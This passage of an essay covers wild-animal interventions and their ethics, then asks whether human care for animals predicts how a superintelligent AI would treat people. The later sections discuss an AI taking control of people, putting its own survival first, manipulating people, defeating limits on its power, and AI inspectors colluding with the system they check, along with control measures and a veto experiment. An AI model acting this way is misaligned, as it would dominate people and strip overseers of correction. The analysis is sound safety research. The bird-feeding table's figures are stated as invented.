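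The committee expected the herds to grow by about 30 per cent a year and to lose about 10 per cent each winter to causes other than hunger, which gives a rough idea of how much killing the policy requires.

1,500 × 1.3 × 0.9 = 1,755

Rangers would then have to remove about 255 animals a year to bring the population back to 1,500. The policy replaces occasional mass hunger with regular shooting of animals that may be healthy. For the animals, a well-aimed shot is almost certainly better than weeks of starvation.

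Managers now watch the animals' condition as well as their numbers. They score how fat the cattle are and have agreed to feed them if the average falls to 2, according to the Dutch forestry service, Staatsbosbeheer (2026). Staatsbosbeheer's *Werkbezoek dieren Oostvaardersplassen* (2025) reports that 218 cattle averaged 3.1 at one visit in 2025, and none scored below 2.

### Vaccines, darts, bird seed and release

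People often intervene in wild animals' lives, though usually for their own reasons. Vaccinating foxes against rabies is probably the most successful case. Europeans had spent decades shooting foxes and gassing their dens without stopping the disease, which also kills people and livestock. In 1978 Swiss vets laid out chicken heads containing a vaccine, and rabies did not spread past the treated area. Other countries followed with factory-made baits. Switzerland declared itself free of fox rabies in 1999, and most of western and central Europe has since got rid of it.

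The vaccine's side effects came later. Swiss fox numbers roughly quadrupled between 1980 and 1995, partly because rabies no longer killed them. Foxes carry a tapeworm that can cause a dangerous liver disease in people. Schweiger and colleagues (2007) found that Swiss cases of the disease rose from about 1 per million people a year in the 1990s to 2.6 in 2001–2005. The disease was still rare, and the vaccine was clearly worth using. Its effect on foxes is harder to judge. Rabies is a horrible way to die, but a fox that escapes it will die of something else, and a larger population means more deaths from hunger, mange and cars.

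Contraception avoids this problem because it prevents births. On Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland, wild horses were damaging the dunes and salt marshes. From 1994 the National Park Service used darts to give mares a vaccine that stops sperm from fertilising their eggs. The herd stopped growing within about two years. It took 11 years to shrink from 175 to about 135 because the horses already there lived on. It later reached the park's target of 80 to 100.

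The mares seemed to benefit, since pregnancy and nursing are hard on a horse that lives on marsh grass. Kirkpatrick and Turner (2007) reported that untreated mares died at an average age of about 6, while those treated for three years or more died at about 20. Treatment may not have caused much of this gap, because a mare has to survive for several years to get three years of treatment. But the treated mares were also in better condition. The main side effects are that mares treated for many years may not become fertile again, and that treated mares in another island herd changed groups more often, which can unsettle the other horses.

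Feeding garden birds is a much more popular intervention, and people do it out of affection. Plummer and colleagues (2019) found that British gardens with feeders attracted a wider range of species over 40 years, and that species that use feeders tended to increase. But in 2005 a parasite that had long infected pigeons began killing British finches. It makes swallowing difficult, so infected birds can starve even when food is available, and they leave saliva on the food they drop. Robinson and colleagues (2010) found that by 2007 breeding greenfinches had declined by 35 per cent and chaffinches by 21 per cent in the worst-hit regions. Feeders probably helped the parasite spread by bringing many birds to the same food.

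People usually rescue a wild animal to help that individual, but the results vary enormously. Volunteers have washed thousands of oiled guillemots, but Sharp (1996) found that cleaned birds in North America typically survived for only days after release. African penguins do far better. When the ship *Treasure* sank off South Africa in 2000, rescuers cleaned about 19,000 oiled penguins and drove a similar number of unoiled ones hundreds of kilometres up the coast. While these swam home, people removed much of the oil. Later monitoring found that the cleaned penguins survived about as well as others but raised fewer chicks.

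Moving wild animals can also kill them. Adams, Hadidian and Flyger (2004) followed 38 grey squirrels that people had moved from American suburbs to a forest. Within 88 days, 97 per cent had died or disappeared from the area. Some of the missing may have survived, but a householder who drives a squirrel to the woods would never find out. *Elephants can relearn how to live wild after years in captivity* (Runwal, 2026) reports that 11 rehabilitated elephants behaved much like wild ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that they will survive as well as wild elephants.

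### Trying out a pause in bird feeding

These cases suggest a cautious approach to intervention, in which people first identify the harm and check that they can change it. They then try the change on a small scale, monitor other species as well as the one they mean to help, and make sure they can stop. The fox vaccine did well on most of these points, but people were slow to connect it with tapeworms. Stopping was hard at the Oostvaardersplassen because the cattle could not legally leave alive.

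Suppose a bird charity is deciding whether to ask people to stop putting out seed from May to October, which includes the months when the finch disease is usually worst. The disease clearly does harm, since vets can identify the parasite in dead birds, but a pause might not help because finches could infect each other at ponds or in farmyards instead.

The charity picks 40 villages and asks a random 20 to pause. It assigns whole villages because finches fly between gardens. Volunteers collect dead greenfinches for a vet who does not know which village each bird came from. They also put rings on greenfinches' legs to see how many are still alive the next spring, and count house sparrow chicks in case those need the seed. The invented results look like this:

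| | Feeding paused | Feeding as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Infected greenfinches found per village | 2 | 6 |
| Ringed greenfinches alive next spring | 52% | 44% |
| House sparrow chicks fledged per nest | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The first row alone would not be enough evidence, because without feeders, sick finches may die in hedges where nobody finds them. The ringed birds are better evidence because more of them survived. The sparrows seem to have managed without the seed, at least in that year.

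The charity could now extend the pause to more villages and keep counting, preferably through a cold, wet spring, when parent birds struggle to find insects. If sparrow chicks started to die, people could put the feeders back the same day.

### Whether to reduce suffering that people did not cause

People put up the bird feeders, so few would object if people took them down. Philosophers disagree more about suffering that people did not help cause. The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta argues that it matters just as much. Someone who finds a starving dog does not first ask whether a human starved it, and Horta sees no reason to treat a starving deer differently. He wants people to help wild animals where they can do so safely, and to research ways of helping many more.

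Horta also thinks the problem is vast because of how most animals reproduce. If a frog lays 6,000 eggs in her life and the number of frogs stays the same, on average about two of her offspring survive to breed. Nearly all the others die young, many by starving or being eaten. If these animals can feel, he argues, nature probably contains far more suffering than happiness.

Whether suffering outweighs enjoyment among wild animals depends on whether animals such as tadpoles feel anything, and on how much pleasure a short life can contain. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model which implied that suffering must be greater. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found a mistake in the model and concluded that either could be greater. People can justify treating a starving deer without settling this question, but to justify redesigning nature they would probably have to show that suffering is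 greater.

Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), they argue that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to currently predict whether a large intervention, such as editing the genes of a wild species, would reduce or increase suffering. They call for models that can predict the effects on animals' wellbeing as well as on ecosystems.

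The fox vaccine supports Delon and Purves's worry, since it affected fox numbers and tapeworms in ways few people foresaw. It also shows that an intervention can be worth making despite such surprises. Their argument is about large-scale schemes and is much weaker against a trial in 20 villages. Horta can add that people already change ecosystems constantly by farming, building and fishing, with no better idea of how this affects the animals.

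Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka object to large interventions for a different reason. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that wild animals form self-governing communities with a right to their territory, somewhat as nations do. People should stop invading that territory and should make up for the harm they cause there, for example by building crossings under roads. They may rescue individual animals or help after a disaster, but may not take control of animals' lives, even to make them safer. An elephant permanently protected from hunger and predators no longer decides where to go or whom to live with.

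Horta replied in 2013 that a community in which nearly all the young die is more like a failed state than a sovereign one. If a human country lost its children at that rate, outsiders would think they had a duty to step in. Donaldson and Kymlicka do not regard predation and hunger as proof that animals are failing to govern themselves, since no wild community could do without predation and hunger. Their point is reasonable for wolves and elephants, which make decisions together and teach their young, but it is harder to apply to frogs, most of which leave their eggs and never meet their offspring.

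The red deer at the Oostvaardersplassen lived in herds and found their own food, but people had chosen their territory and fenced them in. By Donaldson and Kymlicka's reasoning, the managers could hardly cite the deer's independence as a reason not to feed them while the fence was still up.

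## Whether the findings apply to other unequal parties

All the evidence so far concerns one stronger party, human beings, but some writers use it to predict how another might behave. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, recalls a remark from 1970 by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. If people were lucky, Minsky said, computers might decide to keep them as pets. The reasoning behind such comparisons goes roughly like this:

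1. People's care for animals often fails in recognisable ways, such as overlooked illness, profitable crowding and rules that nobody enforces.
2. The capability gap and the communication gap cause these failures.
3. Advanced AI and people will have similar gaps between them.
4. So advanced AI will probably fail people in similar ways.

There is plenty of evidence that care fails in these ways, though it also succeeds often enough to need explaining. The evidence that the gaps cause these failures is much weaker. The gaps do make many of the failures possible, since nobody could keep a sow in a crate if she could open it or take legal action. But a pet pig can't understand or complain any better than a farmed pig, and people treat the two very differently. *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (Kymlicka and Donaldson, 2014) reports that after Hurricane Katrina, a new US law required emergency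 services to prepare to rescue companion animals, but not farm or laboratory animals. The gaps are much the same in each case, so they cannot explain the difference.

People have also treated each other terribly even when neither gap existed. Slaveholders, for example, were no more intelligent than the people they enslaved and could understand their complaints. In 3:16am's *Multiculturalism, Animal Rights and Inclusive Citizenship*, Kymlicka points out that the usual reasons for excluding animals from politics, such as a supposed lack of reason, were once used to exclude women, the poor and racialised groups.

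At least five other causes could explain much of the animal record: low moral standing, profit from the animal's body, habit, ignorance and lack of accountability. Cases where some of these were absent or changed help separate them. American slaughterhouses handled cattle better once a big customer threatened to leave, although the cattle had the same standing and were still sold for meat, so accountability matters in its own right. Laboratories kept lifting mice by the tail for a decade after researchers found a better way, apparently out of habit, since there was no profit in it. Owners of flat-faced dogs regard them as family and do not eat them, but often fail to recognise that they are short of breath, so ignorance can do harm without low standing or profit. Ignorance doesn't explain lameness in chickens, because the companies know about it and know what slower-growing birds cost.

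Low standing is the hardest cause to isolate, because the animals with the least legal protection are often those whose use is worth the most money. No experiment has varied these causes one at a time. Most likely, the gaps allow harm and the other causes mostly determine how much occurs, so predictions about another pair should depend on which of those causes it shares.

### People with severe cognitive disabilities

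Some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot speak, plan a day or say where it hurts, so the gap in ability between them and their carers can be wide. But they have full legal standing, many have relatives who love them, and nobody farms them. If they also receive poor care, then low legal standing and the profit made from animals' bodies cannot fully explain why animals are poorly cared for.

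Care for people with learning disabilities does fail, sometimes in the same ways as care for animals. A confidential inquiry into deaths in south-west England, published in 2013, found that women with learning disabilities died about 20 years younger than women in the general population, and men about 13 years younger than other men. Good healthcare could have prevented 37 per cent of these deaths, compared with 13 per cent in the general population. The inquiry covered mild as well as severe disabilities, and some disabilities bring other illnesses. Still, a carer who attributes a sign of pain to the disability makes much the same mistake as an owner who thinks laboured breathing is normal for the breed.

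Inspection has failed as well. In 2011 an undercover BBC reporter filmed staff slapping and taunting patients at Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol that charged about £3,500 a week per patient. A senior nurse had already complained to the care regulator, which did not follow up. After the broadcast the hospital closed, and a court sentenced 11 staff, six of them to prison.

Poor communication and weak oversight seem to be enough to let illness go unnoticed and cruelty stay hidden, even when the victims have rights and families. Those rights still make a large difference. No law lets a care company cripple its residents to save money, and people went to prison for slapping patients at Winterbourne View.

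### Taking part in decisions with support

*Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* (2023) reports that campaigners for people with significant cognitive disabilities routinely ask for full citizenship as well as good care. Kymlicka and Donaldson write that United Nations conventions on children and on people with disabilities give even very young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities a right to help shape the rules they live by. Those around them have to learn what they express without words.

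Suppose a man who does not speak becomes distressed at bath time. A support worker could offer baths in the morning on some days and in the evening on others, and note when he walks to the bathroom willingly and when he pulls away. The man's responses would then help set the household's timetable, even though he doesn't know what a timetable is. Researchers use much the same method to test which cage floors hens prefer, but nobody has a duty to give the hens the floor they choose.

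Kymlicka and Donaldson want to extend citizenship to domesticated animals, because people brought them into human society and bred them to depend on it. They discuss Bill and Lou, two oxen who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg, Bill would not work with another ox, and the college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers. A sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college refused because retired oxen would go on eating and emitting greenhouse gases. As citizens, the oxen would have had a right to healthcare and retirement. They might also have had duties, such as contributing work that suited them. Bill's refusal to work with a new partner did not protect him, because nobody was obliged to respect it.

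In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, Wasserman and McMahan accept that representatives can help many people with cognitive limitations to decide, vote and deliberate. But they argue that this cannot secure equality for people with the most radical limitations, including those who lack self-consciousness. If someone has no view on a housing policy, a helper who votes on it for them is not passing on their decision. A contribution to GLOBALCIT's online debate *Political Animals* raises a similar doubt about animals. It accepts that people and animals make decisions together at some sanctuaries, but asks what standard of equality could apply.

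Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026), in *Scale Political*, still hold that people should write shared rules with domesticated animals instead of only on their behalf. Their view is convincing for rules whose effects an animal soon feels. An ox can show which field he prefers and whether he will accept the yoke, but he cannot have a view on the college's emissions, the issue that decided whether he lived.

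### Why a kind master is still a master

Sparrow thinks people should not want a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, to look after them, even if it did so well. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices "on an arbitrary basis", meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. This is true even if the stronger party never interferes. A dog allowed to roam the house is still dominated, because its owner can shut the door at any time.

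Sparrow likens a friendly AI that interferes only for people's good to a benevolent dictator. He also thinks it would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they want and carry it out, as a civil service does. A government stays answerable because its citizens can ultimately overthrow it, he argues, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence. Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people would not satisfy him, because it would have to be incapable of acting against them. He doubts that engineers could achieve this, and notes that making the AI's motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent.

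Animal welfare science cannot show whether domination is bad in itself. By the definition of welfare used here, a healthy and contented spaniel is doing well no matter how little say it has over its life. People in the spaniel's position would know they were dominated and might mind a great deal, so domination could make their lives worse in a way that has no close equivalent in dogs.

The animal record does support a more practical version of Sparrow's worry, that unchecked kindness may not last, as when a pet's owner stops caring. Sparrow also assumes, following the literature on superintelligence, that a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If people kept a real ability to stop it, perhaps by controlling its chips or electricity, it would be more like a powerful government than a pet owner.

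### A test that a sanctuary would fail

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, use people's treatment of animals as the model for a test. Their Shepherd Test judges an AI by how it treats less capable agents, and gives it four scores from 0 to 1:

- how far it uses the weaker agents for its own goals
- how far it controls what they do
- how much care it gives them without direct benefit to itself
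- how much priority it gives to its own survival

The AI has to reach separate thresholds for care, use, control and survival. The last three are far above 0.5, while the care threshold lies between two limits that the paper doesn't specify. Suppose the care threshold is 0.4 and the others are 0.8. An AI that scores 0.5 for care and 0.9 for everything else passes, but one that scores 1.0 for care and 0.1 for use fails. So a shepherd who looks after lambs and then sells them for meat could pass, but an animal sanctuary would fail because it makes no use of its animals.

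Bouneffouf and colleagues say that an AI able to nurture, manipulate and use weaker agents has crossed a potentially dangerous threshold. If passing the test were only a danger signal, it would make some sense to give high scores for using and controlling the weak. But they also say that an AI that passes would recognise the risks of "domesticating" humans and avoid them, and they raise the idea of certifying AI systems as "Shepherd-compliant". High scores for use and control give no reason to expect that restraint. Their description also requires the AI to justify its conduct morally, but the formula has no score for justification.

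They suggest trying the test in simulations, or in a home where one robot is in charge of a cleaning robot, a toy robot and a simulated pet. This could show whether the robot in charge lets the others recharge when doing so reduces its own reward. A regulator who wanted to protect people would do better to score the condition of the weaker party and drop the requirement to use it.

### Giving AI a mother's instincts

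Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped lead to modern AI, hopes that developers can make the stronger party care. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", according to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that it was not clear how to do this technically. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves human agency.

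Babies show that a far more capable party can take good care of a weaker one. But babies are protected by more than their mothers' instinct. Hinton himself mentioned the social pressure on mothers, and relatives, doctors and courts also look out for babies. Unlike dogs, babies also usually grow up to be the equals of those who care for them. If AI stays far ahead of people, pet owners may be a closer comparison than mothers. Owners who love their pets mostly provide food and veterinary care, but they often overlook obesity.

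Hinton expected that most AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. By October 2026 he was questioning whether such a drive could last in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton has also said even a very benevolent AI, if it were much smarter than people, would often take control simply to get things done. That is close to the situation Sparrow warns against.

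In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tests a small version of the proposal in a simulated world where a few people get thirsty and a neural network can either bring them water or earn reward from a task of its own. Balogh proves that if neither the network's goal nor its information depends on what happens to the people, it learns the same behaviour no matter what harms them. Someone therefore has to supply the care from outside.

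Balogh uses a veto, which rules out harmful actions whenever an acceptable one exists. Penalizing harm is less secure, because a penalty of 10 points stops a harmful action worth 8 points but not one worth 12. Small fines on kennels have the same weakness. The veto also covers later harm. If the thirsty person's water is poisoned and time is short, the network has to replace it at once, because continuing its own task would do no immediate harm but would leave too little time to help. Harm depends on what happens to the thirsty person, whatever anyone reports, so the veto relies on the equivalent of an animal-based measure.

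Networks with these protections did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the water world has only 27 kinds of situation, all listed in advance, and Balogh did not test a network more capable than its teacher. The work also does not show whether a network that could remove the veto would keep it, which is Hinton's question.

An AI that cared about people might still care for them badly. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, distinguishes caring for people from catering to them. An AI that drafts people's messages, arranges their commitments and always picks the best option may leave them less able to work out what matters to them or to keep promises to one another. Rousse argues for this but offers no measurements. An owner who always gives in to a dog begging for biscuits does it similar harm. However, a carer who puts people's good above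 what they say they want has a ready excuse for overruling them. Rousse wants AI to support people's judgement instead of replacing it.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, asks how a superintelligence that could feel might regard people. He lists eight principles it might follow and rates his confidence in each, though he acknowledges that he has no empirical evidence. He has high confidence that it would put its own needs above humans', and that it might treat people well in the hope that its own successors would treat it well. People's treatment of animals fits the first of these principles better than the second. He has low confidence that it would feel any special duty to its makers, but he is confident that it would give weaker beings the benefit of the doubt about whether they can feel. British law now does this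 for lobsters, but people elsewhere still farm crustaceans in vast numbers, so such a principle can coexist with a good deal of harm.

### Four differences between people and animals

People can say what is wrong, bargain and organise, so a stronger party could ask them what they want instead of testing them with weighted doors. But speech protects people only if the other party has to respond. Enslaved people could complain, but their owners could ignore them. A much cleverer party could also influence what people ask for. Hinton suggests that AI might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. And like the pigs exposed to ammonia, people can't object to a harm they haven't noticed.

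People also build and train AI, whereas hens never shaped the farmers who keep them. This is probably the most important difference in people's favour, at least while they can still correct what they have built. It helps less if developers compete for customers, as chicken farmers do, or copy the same mistake into millions of systems. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes reducing control gradually as AI matures, as parents do, and negotiating its goals with it. Parents can give up control partly because other adults and the law will still restrain their grown children. An agreement with a party that will soon be far stronger gives little protection unless something can still enforce it.

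An AI may have no use for human bodies. If so, it would lack the incentive that led people to breed fast-growing chickens, but also the incentive farmers have to feed their animals. Wild mammals have declined steeply, partly because people hunted them but also because people wanted their land. An AI seeking land and electricity could similarly harm people even if it needed nothing from them.

Finally, an AI may not share the attachment that mammals feel for their young. It might be unmoved by a helpless face, and people would then lack the protection that pets enjoy. It might also avoid some of the failings of human carers, since it would not share their liking for flat-faced pets and might never get tired at the end of a shift. If developers made it fond of people, it could still want to breed or reshape them to suit its preferences, as people have done with dogs.

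### What carries over

Some findings apply to other unequal parties as warnings because they depend on very little about the carer's mind. A carer that means well may not know how the other party is doing. A carer that gains from a harm is likely to tolerate it, and more so if its competitors do. Rules give little protection if enforcing them is optional. These warnings apply to any carer with goals of its own and incomplete knowledge, which could include an AI, a care home or a government. They can't be used to estimate how likely the failures are, because the evidence covers only one dominant species.

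Other findings apply as ways to arrange care. People could measure the weaker party's condition directly, give it choices that work even if the carer misunderstands it, oblige someone to respect its refusals, and test changes on a small scale while they are still reversible. All of these should be easier when the weaker party is a person than when it is a hen.

Inspection and advocacy are harder to transfer. The humans who inspect farms, film in kennels or argue for elephants in court are about as capable as the animals' carers. People under a superintelligence would have no ally as capable as it is, unless other AI systems took that role and could be trusted not to side with the system they were checking. People could inspect the superintelligence themselves only while they could still understand what they were inspecting.

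The detailed results do not apply to other unequal parties. The grams of paper that keep a mouse warm, the floor that hens prefer and the share of cattle that moo depend on particular bodies and buildings. The strength of people's affection for dogs comes from mammalian psychology and thousands of years of living together, so it is not evidence about whether an AI would feel the same about people.
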